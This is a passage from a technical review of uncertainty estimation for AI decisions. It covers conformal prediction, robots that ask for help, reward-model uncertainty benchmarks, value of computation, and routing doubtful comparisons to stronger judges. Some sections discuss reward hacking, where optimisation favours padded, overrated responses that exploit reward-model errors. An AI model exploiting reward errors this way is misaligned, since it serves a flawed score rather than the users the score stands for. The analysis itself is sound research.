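The Laplace approximation and dropout both depend on settings that the developer picks, and neither method shows whether they were chosen well. Conformal prediction instead uses a model's scores on held-out examples with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It works with any model, including one that keeps only a point estimate.

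### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose an assistant has to decide which of five things a user means by an instruction, and a language model gives each meaning a probability. The developer accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 earlier instructions whose meaning the users confirmed. The model did not train on any of them. The developer then follows three steps:

1. For each of the 99 instructions, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right meaning.
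2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new instruction, keep every meaning with an error score of at most 0.85, which is every meaning with a probability of at least 0.15.

With n examples and an error rate of ε, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 - ε), rounded up.

The proof ranks the error score of the new instruction's right meaning together with the other 99 scores, from lowest to highest. It assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set omits the right meaning only if the new score is above the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means it ranks 91 or higher. Ten of the 100 ranks meet this condition, so the set contains the right meaning with probability 90%. This probability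 is called the coverage, and ties can only raise it.

The proof does not require an accurate model. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) notes that even random scores would produce valid sets, but the sets would have to be large. Sets from a poor model are therefore still reliable, but less useful because they are larger.

The extra computation is one sort in advance and five comparisons per instruction. Most of the effort is human, because people have to supply the 99 right answers. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 examples the developer might have collected. The true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could end up with 85%.

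### Acting on the size of the set

A system can act when the set contains one option and ask a person to choose when it contains several. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a robot planner that follows this rule. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction removes the improbable ones. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both options may remain, in which case the robot asks which bowl to use.

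If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the set omits the right one, so the coverage rate is also a success rate. In tasks with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest probability that the right option had at any step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. Without help, it completed only 38% of trials. A rival method added options until the model's probabilities for them reached a chosen total. When tuned to plan equally well, it asked for help at 72% of steps. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of steps but not their execution. In a kitchen test, 87% of plans were right, above the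 target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

KnowNo used 400 calibration examples, which took people 1.5 to 4 hours to label. Ren and colleagues also tried an ensemble of 20 differently worded prompts, which took 20 times as much computation when the robot was running. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so the ensemble gave it a probability of zero. When they replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the planner still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

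*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that chooses which of several experts to defer to. It picks the expert who has been best at telling apart the options left in the set, even if another expert is more accurate overall. In tests on image classification, this needed up to 91.3% fewer expert-labelled examples than methods that train a model to decide when to defer. Setting a lower error rate leads to larger sets and more deferral. If the rate is too low, the sets contain nearly every option and no longer help to pick a specialist.

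Vishwakarma and colleagues ask the language model the question again, listing only the remaining options. This takes a second pass through the model and generally raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but at 95% coverage the shortened list omits the right answer for up to 5% of questions.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person lists plausible answers and an AI system then removes some and adds others. Calibration uses one threshold for answers on the person's list and another for answers that are not, which gives two separate guarantees. One limits how often the system removes a right answer the person listed, and the other sets a minimum rate at which it adds a right answer the person missed.

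### From choices to hidden rewards

These methods all need calibration cases with known right answers, and nobody has such cases for human values. A developer can see that a user picked one response over another, but not how much more the user values it or whether the pick was a mistake. It is easy to build a conformal set for the user's next choice, but its size reflects both lack of evidence and noise in the user's choices. Under a logistic choice model, a user picks the better response only 73% of the time when the true reward gap is 1. Even with a perfect reward model, the set would have to include both responses to cover this user's pick 90% of the time.

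Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, propose a way to calibrate hidden quantities through their visible effects. Their method, LatentCP, needs a formula that links the hidden quantity to what people can observe, but it does not need a prior. For rewards, the Bradley–Terry model is such a formula. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, use it to train language models. They choose an error rate γ for choices and a larger error rate α for rewards, then proceed as follows:

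1. They train a first policy with DPO on some of the comparisons, and use other comparisons to build conformal sets for choices with error rate γ.
2. For a new pair of responses, they keep every reward gap that would make the person's choice fall inside the set with probability at least 1 - γ/α.
3. They train the final policy on pairs without labels. For each pair, they assume the reward gap, among those kept, that makes the policy's predictions look worst.

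The set of reward gaps that the method keeps contains the true gap with probability at least 1 - α. To prove this, let R be the probability, under the true gap, that the person's choice falls outside the conformal choice set. The choice sets have error rate γ, so R is at most γ on average. The method discards the true gap only if R is greater than γ/α. Since R is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that this happens with probability at most γ ÷ (γ/α), which is α.

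Moving from choices to rewards loses a lot of precision. If γ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% for choices to 70% for rewards, and the sets are very wide.

| Choices in the conformal set | Reward gaps kept (first minus second) | Preference that training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| First response only | 0.69 or more | 67% for the first |
| Second response only | -0.69 or less | 67% for the second |
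| Both | Any gap | 50% for each |

A set with one choice gives the direction of the preference and a minimum strength, but no maximum. A set with both choices places no limit on the reward gap. On human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, sets with a target coverage of 90% contained an average of 1.66 of the two choices, so most contained both. For rankings of six responses, sets with a similar target contained an average of 437 of the 720 possible orders. In simulations with known rewards, the reward sets contained the truth 97.5% of the time when the guarantee required only 70%, so they were much wider than necessary.

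Wide sets also bias the policy. If 95% of people would choose the first response, the training target is still 67%. Liu and colleagues prove that, in some cases, adding more unlabelled pairs cannot remove this bias. In a simulation, increasing the number of unlabelled pairs from 128 to about a million reduced the policy's shortfall by 95%, but the shortfall then levelled off above zero.

On real data, LatentCP-DPO predicted preferences only slightly more accurately than ordinary DPO, scoring 66.6% compared with 66.5% on the ranking data and 59.7% compared with 58.4% on HelpSteer2. The benefit was clearest when Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% as it fitted the false labels, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%.

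Conformal calibration may not explain that benefit. When a set contains one choice and the policy agrees with it, the training objective is identical to label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a fixed part of each label's weight to the opposite answer. In the test with flipped labels, the amount of smoothing, γ/α, was 0.2, exactly the share of labels that were false. A comparison with DPO plus 20% label smoothing would show whether the conformal sets added anything.

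LatentCP does not need a correct prior, but its guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model correctly describing how people choose. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the error rate for rewards can rise to α(1 + Δ/γ). With the values above, a Δ of 0.05 could raise it from 30% to 45%.

### When the average hides the important cases

A guarantee of 90% coverage applies to all cases taken together, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of cases. Suppose 5% of the instructions an assistant receives involve permanent deletion. If its prediction sets contain the right meaning for 94% of the other instructions but only 14% of deletions, overall coverage is still 90%. A developer who checked only the overall figure would not see that the method fails on most deletions, which cannot be undone.

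Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual kind of case from limited data without further assumptions. A developer can instead name groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, but this takes more data. With a 1% error rate, a group needs at least 99 examples before the method can exclude anything, and collecting 99 deletions would take about 2,000 ordinary instructions. As with fixed rules about when to ask, somebody also has to anticipate which groups matter.

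Coverage also counts all errors equally. Conformal risk control generalises conformal prediction to limit the average loss instead, so a developer can give a wrongful deletion 60 times the weight of a trivial mistake. The developer then chooses the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss on held-out examples, plus a small allowance for the new case, below a limit. The original method requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss on any example. This holds when more caution only enlarges the prediction set, but can fail when it means choosing different actions.

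### How optimisation breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when a system searches for responses that score well. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 of a model's responses was padded and overrated. A conformal method calibrated on the model's ordinary output could give every padded response a range that excludes the true value and still achieve 90% coverage, because these responses make up only 0.1 of the 10 percentage points of error allowed. But a search over 1,000 responses would probably find a padded one and choose it for its high score, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to responses selected this way.

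Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that earlier conformal methods could provide valid sets for a fixed policy's actions, but that using those sets to select a policy voids the guarantee. The selected policy depends on the calibration data, and selection favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

Their remedy relies on the developer knowing exactly how a new policy differs from an old one, even without knowing how people will react to it. It starts from a policy already known to be safe, with records of its responses and any violations. Each record is weighted by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. If the new policy is ten times as likely to produce padding, each padded response in the records counts ten times as much. The method sets a strict limit on this ratio, then loosens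 it as long as the weighted risk, plus an allowance for the unseen case, stays within the user's tolerance.

The system enforces the limit on risk while it runs, by generating candidate responses and rejecting some. This takes more computation than generating a single response, but a developer can change the limit without retraining. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

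The method needs a safe policy to start from, and its guarantee concerns average risk, so a particular deployment can exceed the risk limit. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) add that after repeated updates, the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 orders for 20 data points. Prinster and colleagues use an approximation in practice, but their proof covers only the exact weights, so a shortage of computation weakens the guarantee itself. Guo and colleagues offer a faster approximation and a rule that keeps the chosen policy's risk below the limit with high probability, but they prove this only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows.

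Another approach, the online version of the method by Noorani and colleagues, adjusts the threshold after each case, when the system learns the right answer. If the system's set missed the answer, the threshold rises by η(1 - ε). Otherwise it falls by ηε, where η is a step size. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the error rate settles near one in ten even if the data change.

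This helps when people adjust to the system, for example by listing fewer answers once they trust it to add the missing ones. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to conversations, where each reply from the AI can change what the person proposes next and calibrating in advance is not feasible.

The adaptive guarantee is an average over time, so errors can still cluster in the weeks after a change. It also requires somebody to reveal the right answer after each case. An assistant that acts without asking whenever its prediction set contains only one option may never learn that it misread the user. Prinster and colleagues' method similarly needs records of which responses caused a violation. If a violation means going against what somebody really values, the only evidence is again a noisy human judgement.

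LatentCP-DPO uses neither remedy. Its sets cover responses like those in the comparison data, but the trained policy generates its own. The paper's bound on the policy's shortfall therefore includes a factor that grows when the comparisons provide little information about the responses the policy might produce.

### What a set leaves out

A conformal set lists the plausible options but does not give their probabilities. With a probability threshold of 15%, an assistant tidying a shared drive would keep both "the user wants the drafts gone" and "the user needs them" whether their probabilities were 80% and 20% or the reverse. The value of information is an average over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, so the assistant cannot calculate it from the set alone.

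An assistant that uses the size of the set to decide whether to ask can fail to ask when it should, or ask unnecessarily. If there is a 0.9 probability that the user wants the drafts deleted, the set contains only that option, so the assistant deletes them for an expected reward of 3, when asking first would yield 8. If two file names are equally acceptable, the set contains both, so the assistant interrupts the user even though either name would do. A better rule would ask only when the options in the set call for different actions, but it would still delete the drafts, because that set has only one option.

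Kiyani and colleagues defend sets as the right summary for risk-averse decision-makers. They agree that calibrated probabilities are the right form of information for someone who maximises expected reward. But a risk-averse person may want to maximise the reward that an action achieves with, say, 90% probability, known in finance as value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy for this aim always amounts to building a suitable set and choosing the action with the best worst case inside it, so a well-designed set contains everything in the full distribution that is relevant to this person's decision.

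Like the earlier assistant that ranked actions by their worst outcome, this one would leave the drafts on the shared drive alone if the probability that the user wants them gone is 0.8. At 0.95, it would delete them without asking, because deletion yields +10 in more than 90% of cases. Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the remaining cases are, so the assistant would make the same decision if the possible loss were 6,000 instead of 60. A set can support caution about fairly probable harms, but using it this way gives little protection against rare disasters and little reason to ask questions.

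Kiyani and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker knows the reward of every action under every outcome. When the reward function is unknown, the set must contain reward functions, as it does in LatentCP-DPO. If both choices then remain plausible, either response could be worse than the other by any amount, and a worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer one.

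## Which cheap method does best when they are tested side by side?

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) found that a Laplace approximation on the last layer did best in most settings, though the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. The tests did not measure which method leads to better decisions about when to act and when to ask.

### Four methods on the same comparisons

The researchers, based at ETH Zurich, tested four designs.

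| Method | How it produces a spread of rewards | What training adjusts | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks | The heads only | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own head | Small added weights in every layer | 4 billion |
| Dropout on a DPO model | 20 random patterns of switched-off signals | The whole model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | One head and a covariance matrix | The head only | 32 billion |

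Each head in the first design has two layers of 128 units, so it can learn curved relationships that a linear head cannot. With 4,096 features, the 20 heads have about 11 million weights in total, fewer than the 16.8 million entries in the last design's covariance matrix.

The researchers trained every design on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The backbones were Qwen 3 models, which are general language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already trained to judge responses, using about 26 million comparisons. The researchers tested the designs on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

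### Counting confident errors

A confident error, in *RewardUQ*'s terms, is a wrong prediction in which the two responses' reward ranges do not overlap. A low rate of confident errors is easy to achieve with ranges so wide that the model is never confident, so the researchers combine it with the rate of confident correct predictions in a ranking score:

score = CT/(T + αF) - CF/(F + αT)

T and F are the shares of comparisons that the model gets right and wrong, and CT and CF are the shares it gets confidently right and confidently wrong. The constant α, which the researchers set to 0.2, determines how much overall accuracy matters. With α = 0, the score depends only on how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong. With α = 1, the score is CT - CF.

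The next table applies the formula to four invented reward models. A point estimate has ranges of zero width, so it is always confident.

| Reward model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 50% | 4% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 80% | 60% | 8% | 0.49 |
| Point estimate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| More accurate point estimate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

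The bold model makes twice as many confident errors as the cautious one but still scores slightly higher. The more accurate point estimate scores higher than both even though it has no measure of uncertainty, so a high score can come from accuracy alone.

*RewardUQ* also reports two measures of calibration. The first groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares each group's average with how often the predictions came true. If a model gives 80% to choices that people make 70% of the time, the error for that group is 0.10. The second applies the same check to the ends of the predicted range, and counts an error only when the true frequency lies outside them. Neither measure is enough alone. A model has no error on the first if it gives every response a 50% chance of winning, because the test includes each pair in both orders, and no error on the second if its range is always 0%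 to 100%.

### The backbone mattered more than the method

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both trained on UltraFeedback.

The researchers list the choice of starting model as the most important factor. Starting from a Skywork model raised both overall accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, and the two methods that freeze the backbone gained most. With the general Qwen 3 models, those two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the backbone's features during training.

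Part of this advantage comes from more evidence, because the Skywork models had already learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the researchers' own training sets contained. A developer with a small budget can still benefit, since someone else has already paid for the training and published the result. But the Bayesian head's ranges don't account for any mistakes the backbone learned from the 26 million comparisons.

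Scores improved by less and less as the backbones grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. Calibration error differed little between methods and was usually below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for ranges. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where the range error rose sharply.

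The Bayesian head's lead is hard to interpret for two reasons. The first is that its ranges extend only half a standard deviation on each side, while those for the ensemble of heads and for dropout extend two. For a normal distribution, these ranges would contain about 38% and 95% of the probability, respectively. Narrower ranges make more predictions count as confident, both right and wrong, so some of the difference in scores may come from the choice of width. Comparing error rates when every method is confident about the same share of pairs would remove this effect.

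*RewardUQ* also compares methods on backbones of equal size, which favours those that need more passes. Scoring a response with eight adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as one pass through a 32-billion-parameter model, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute would want to compare those two options. The methods that need fewer passes lead in most settings despite this disadvantage, but the size of their lead at equal compute is unknown.

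### A second comparison, using ratings

Pan and colleagues published another comparison in June 2026, along with their own method. Their reward model learns from ratings of single responses and predicts several quantiles, which are levels that the rating should fall below with given probabilities. The middle quantile serves as the reward. They then use conformal calibration on a held-out fifth of the training data to choose how many neighbouring intervals to join into a range that should contain the rating 90% of the time.

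In the tests, each method ranked responses by uncertainty and kept the least uncertain half. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted ratings on that half for some of the methods.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall score) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
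| Basic split conformal | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| CLEAR, an adaptive conformal method | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.060 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The ensemble did far better than dropout on UltraFeedback but worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the ranking of the established methods again depends on the data. Basic split conformal prediction barely improved on chance. It gives every response a range of the same width, so it cannot show which responses are doubtful. Pan and colleagues list a Bayesian last-layer method among their baselines but report no results for it, so their experiment does not test the kind of method that led in *RewardUQ*.

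Their own method had the lowest error on all three datasets, but this does not isolate the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Each method predicted the ratings itself and chose its own half of the responses, so a method could have the lowest error because it made better predictions overall or because it chose responses that people rate consistently. Quantiles of ratings mainly describe preference noise, so they share the weakness of variance heads on unfamiliar responses.

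Pan and colleagues designed the ranges for reinforcement learning, where a response with a wide range would count for less. In their abstract, they report less exploitation of reward errors and better-aligned models. However, their experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and they leave evaluating policy training to future work.

Their own example suggests why that evaluation is necessary. A padded response receives a reward of 20 and a concise, helpful one receives 8. The group's average is 9, so ordinary training encourages the padded response and discourages the helpful one. The new method gives the padded response almost no weight, but it still compares every response with the unweighted average of 9. So it would stop encouraging the padded response but continue to discourage the helpful one.

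### Do these scores measure decision-relevant uncertainty?

Neither comparison accounts for the consequences of an error. In *RewardUQ*'s score, at 80% accuracy, one confident error cancels 2.3 confident correct predictions. In the shared-drive example, compared with asking first, deleting without asking gains 1 when the user wants the drafts gone and loses 59 when the user needs them. If the cautious model in the earlier table deleted files whenever it was confident, it would gain 50 and lose 236 over 100 requests, so it would do better by always asking.

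The overlap rule can also lead to needless questions, as with the two equally funny responses discussed earlier. More generally, a system can describe each outcome accurately and still miss how outcomes depend on each other. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, but somebody who wants as many heads as possible in ten flips should start with the second coin, keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This yields 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

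Osband and colleagues tested seven methods on small artificial classification problems. All seven were between 79.0% and 79.6% accurate, with calibration errors of about 0.08, but their losses ranged from 0.95 to 1.38 when they had to predict ten labels together. Ordinary ensembles and dropout had losses of about 1.35, hardly better than a single network's 1.37. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, which keeps the members different where there is little data, reduced the loss to 1.02. The method with the lowest loss used sampling and needed orders of magnitude more computation.

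Methods with more accurate joint predictions also did better on a task where the system had to learn by choosing actions, while accuracy on single predictions did not track success. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a theoretical basis for this by showing that accurate joint predictions allow near-optimal choices in such tasks. The experiments used inputs with only two dimensions, so they do not establish which method would do best on language, but they show that methods can tie on the usual scores and still differ in the decisions they support. For example, if an assistant is unsure about two choices that both depend on a user's taste for humour, it needs to ask only once, but it cannot tell this from separate ranges for each response.

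Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of heads to choose which responses a judge model should compare, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Using the same ensemble to choose pairs with a large plausible gap in quality raised it by 0.120 to 0.127. Melikidze and colleagues tested only one way of estimating uncertainty.

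### What a decision-based test would count

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that researchers should judge uncertainty estimates by their relevance to decisions, and in particular by whether intervening at a given moment would change the outcome. For reward uncertainty, a test could work as follows:

1. Simulate users whose reward functions the experimenters know, including some that do not fit the methods' assumptions.
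2. Give every method the same comparisons and the same total compute for training, scoring and choosing actions. A method that needs fewer passes could use a larger backbone.
3. Offer choices with different stakes, in which the system can act, ask at a known penalty or defer to the user. Some options should come from a search for high estimated rewards, so that overrated responses appear.
4. Apply the same decision rule to every method's estimates.

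On small problems, the experimenters could run a sampler long enough to get a nearly exact posterior and use it to make reference decisions. Regret here is how much less reward a method earns than the reference, after penalties for questions. A missed deferral occurs when the method acts alone but the reference asks or defers, and a needless question is one the reference would not ask. Large models had no exact posterior to compare against, but the experimenters could still measure regret against the best action under each user's known reward function.

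Two methods can make the same number of confident errors but have very different total losses. Suppose each makes 20 confident errors and asks 100 questions in 1,000 requests, with a penalty of 1 per question. The first makes its errors on file names, where a mistake loses 1, and asks about deletions, so it loses 120 in total. The second makes its errors on deletions, where a mistake loses 60, and asks about file names, so it loses 1,300.

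Comparisons need to keep the decision rule fixed because the rule can affect results more than the uncertainty estimate does. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured how many errors in medical images a system avoids by referring 10% of its decisions to a person. Using dropout and one threshold for all images, the system avoided 14.7% of errors. A better rule for choosing what to refer raised this to 38.6%, and then replacing dropout with another method raised it only to 43.2%. Language models can also fail to use good estimates. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for mistakes rose, even though their calibration stayed stable and declining to answer would have been better.

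Fixing the number of questions would help too. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that Bayesian neural networks gave such small uncertainty estimates for eye scans that slightly moving the threshold greatly changed how many cases they referred.

No study appears to have run the whole test for reward uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues compared four posteriors in simulations under one decision rule, but they counted decisions and did not measure lost reward or equalise compute. The closest recent experiment is in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Its assistant uses a language model to propose and weight several accounts of what the user wants, then simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the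 penalty for asking. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

That experiment measured both results and questions, but it only compared rules for asking questions. It did not test ensembles, Laplace approximations or dropout as sources of the probabilities. Running one of those rules with each method's probabilities would show whether the Bayesian head's lead on RewardBench carries over to decisions.

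## When is it worth spending more compute or asking a person?

An AI system that is unsure which action is best can compute for longer, ask a person, or act on what it already knows. A rough estimate of its uncertainty can help it choose, even if nobody knows which estimation method is best. The estimate only has to identify the cases where extra effort would improve the decision most.

### The value of a computation

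The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this choice around 1990. Their work belongs to the theory of bounded rationality, which deals with good decisions by agents that have limited time and computing power. Their rule is to go on computing only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the delay:

value of computation = E[reward of the action chosen afterwards] - expected reward of the action that looks best now - cost of delay

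This applies the value of information to a system's own calculations, so a calculation that cannot change the choice is worth nothing.

Suppose an assistant has to pick one of two train routes for a user. It expects the first route to be better by 1 point, but its estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 2. Half of the variance comes from how often the trains run late, which the assistant can look up. The other half comes from how much the user dislikes changing trains, which only the user knows. Learning either fact alone raises the expected reward by about 0.20, and learning both raises it by about 0.40. If looking up the delays reduces the reward by 0.05 and asking the user reduces it by 0.10, the assistant should start with the delays. If it has already looked them up and still expects a gap of 1, more computation won't help, but asking the user still raises the expected reward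 by a net of about 0.10.

Estimating the improvement also takes computation, and deciding whether to make that estimate would take another estimate, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stopped this regress by having their system make simplifying assumptions. It considers one step of computation at a time and assumes it will act right after that step. This is fast but can miss steps that help only in combination. If the first route leads by 3 points and each of two checks could shift the gap by at most 2, neither check looks useful on its own, but together they could reverse the choice.

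A developer can also use uncertainty estimates, which take little computation, to predict where checking will help most. Suppose a reward model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and its developer can have a perfect judge check only 100 of them. Checking at random corrects 20 errors on average. If the reward model is wrong about 40% of the 100 comparisons it is least sure of, checking those corrects 40. Only the ranking matters here, so estimates that are all ten times too large work just as well. Their size matters when the developer decides how many comparisons to check. If a check takes 1,000 times as much computation as an uncertainty estimate, estimating the uncertainty of all 1,000 comparisons takes as much computation as one check, so saving a single check is enough to make up for it.

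### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) tested this idea on language models. Its reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 6,800 human comparisons. The model reads two responses together and estimates the difference between their rewards, so arbitrary constants in the scores cancel out. Its last layer keeps a covariance matrix similar to the one in the Laplace approximation, and the uncertainty computed from this matrix grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons in writing before judging.

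The table compares this with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
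| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the improvement the judge could provide. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which style can distract from content, sending the judge 44.1% of pairs achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

Counting calls slightly overstates the method's efficiency, because the judge spends longer on doubtful pairs, so Xu and colleagues also measured running time. On RewardBench, the uncertainty rule reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The relative saving was much smaller on RM-Bench, where the rule reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds and random routing would have needed about 2,500 seconds to match it.

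The judge helped most where it could check an answer by working through it. When 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs were sent to the judge, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. Sending every chat pair raised chat accuracy only to 76.8%. If two responses differ purely in taste, more reasoning gives the judge no new evidence about the user.

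The gains shrank when Xu and colleagues used the scores to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of general instructions, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge. It was 29.8% when the judge took the most uncertain 18% of comparisons and 28.5% when the judge took a similar number at random. When the judge took about 6% at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than without the judge. A stronger judge should not make training worse, so differences of one or two points may be partly chance.

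### When does a judge need to reason?

More computation does not always help an uncertain judge. A slow judge may be unsure about the same pair as a quick one, and sometimes it does worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges answering at once with the same models reasoning first. Reasoning improved accuracy most on mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes did harm, for example by introducing considerations irrelevant to the request. Reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a quick verdict on one set of comparisons and 11.2 times as many on another.

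Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to choose between the two modes. They ran both modes on 40,000 comparisons, recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each used, and trained the network to get as many verdicts right as possible within a token budget. On new comparisons of the same kind, it matched and often beat the accuracy of always reasoning, with about half the tokens. It can do better because it skips reasoning in some cases where reasoning would lead the judge to a wrong verdict. On three benchmarks outside its training data, it still did better than switching reasoning on at random.

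This network estimates something closer to the value of computation than the uncertainty rule does, because it learns where the slower mode improves the verdict. However, training it requires running both modes on thousands of labelled examples, and what it learns may not carry over to different requests. Zhang and colleagues prepare for this by giving extra weight in training to examples where the router does badly or uses many tokens. The weights have the same exponential form as those of the imaginary opponent behind the pessimistic reward. In one test, the new comparisons needed more reasoning tokens than the training ones. The version that gave extra weight to examples that used many tokens stayed within its budget, but it was less accurate than the versions that did not.

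### Choosing which comparisons to label

Human judgements are another limited resource. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a method that used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to train a 9-billion-parameter language model and matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

The method adds 100 small networks to the reward model's backbone, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each one combines a fixed random network with a trainable one, the device that had kept ensemble members different in *The Neural Testbed*. Collecting a label takes four steps:

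1. The language model writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. Each of the 100 networks predicts, for every pair of responses, the probability that a person would prefer the first.
3. The program picks the pair on which these probabilities vary most and asks for a judgement.
4. It updates the reward model and then the language model, and moves on to new prompts.

For a prompt about whether a comment is positive or negative, the networks agreed most about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", where a judgement would give the reward model useful information.

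The tenfold saving came from two changes. The method keeps comparing responses from the latest version of the model, whereas ordinary RLHF collects all its comparisons from the starting model. It also uses uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to compare. When Asghari and colleagues ran the online method without these estimates, picking two of the 16 responses at random, it still did much better than ordinary RLHF. Adding the estimates improved it further. They describe both gains as enormous but give a figure only for the combination, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold saving came from the uncertainty estimates. The online training also needed a small constant added to the learning signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it.

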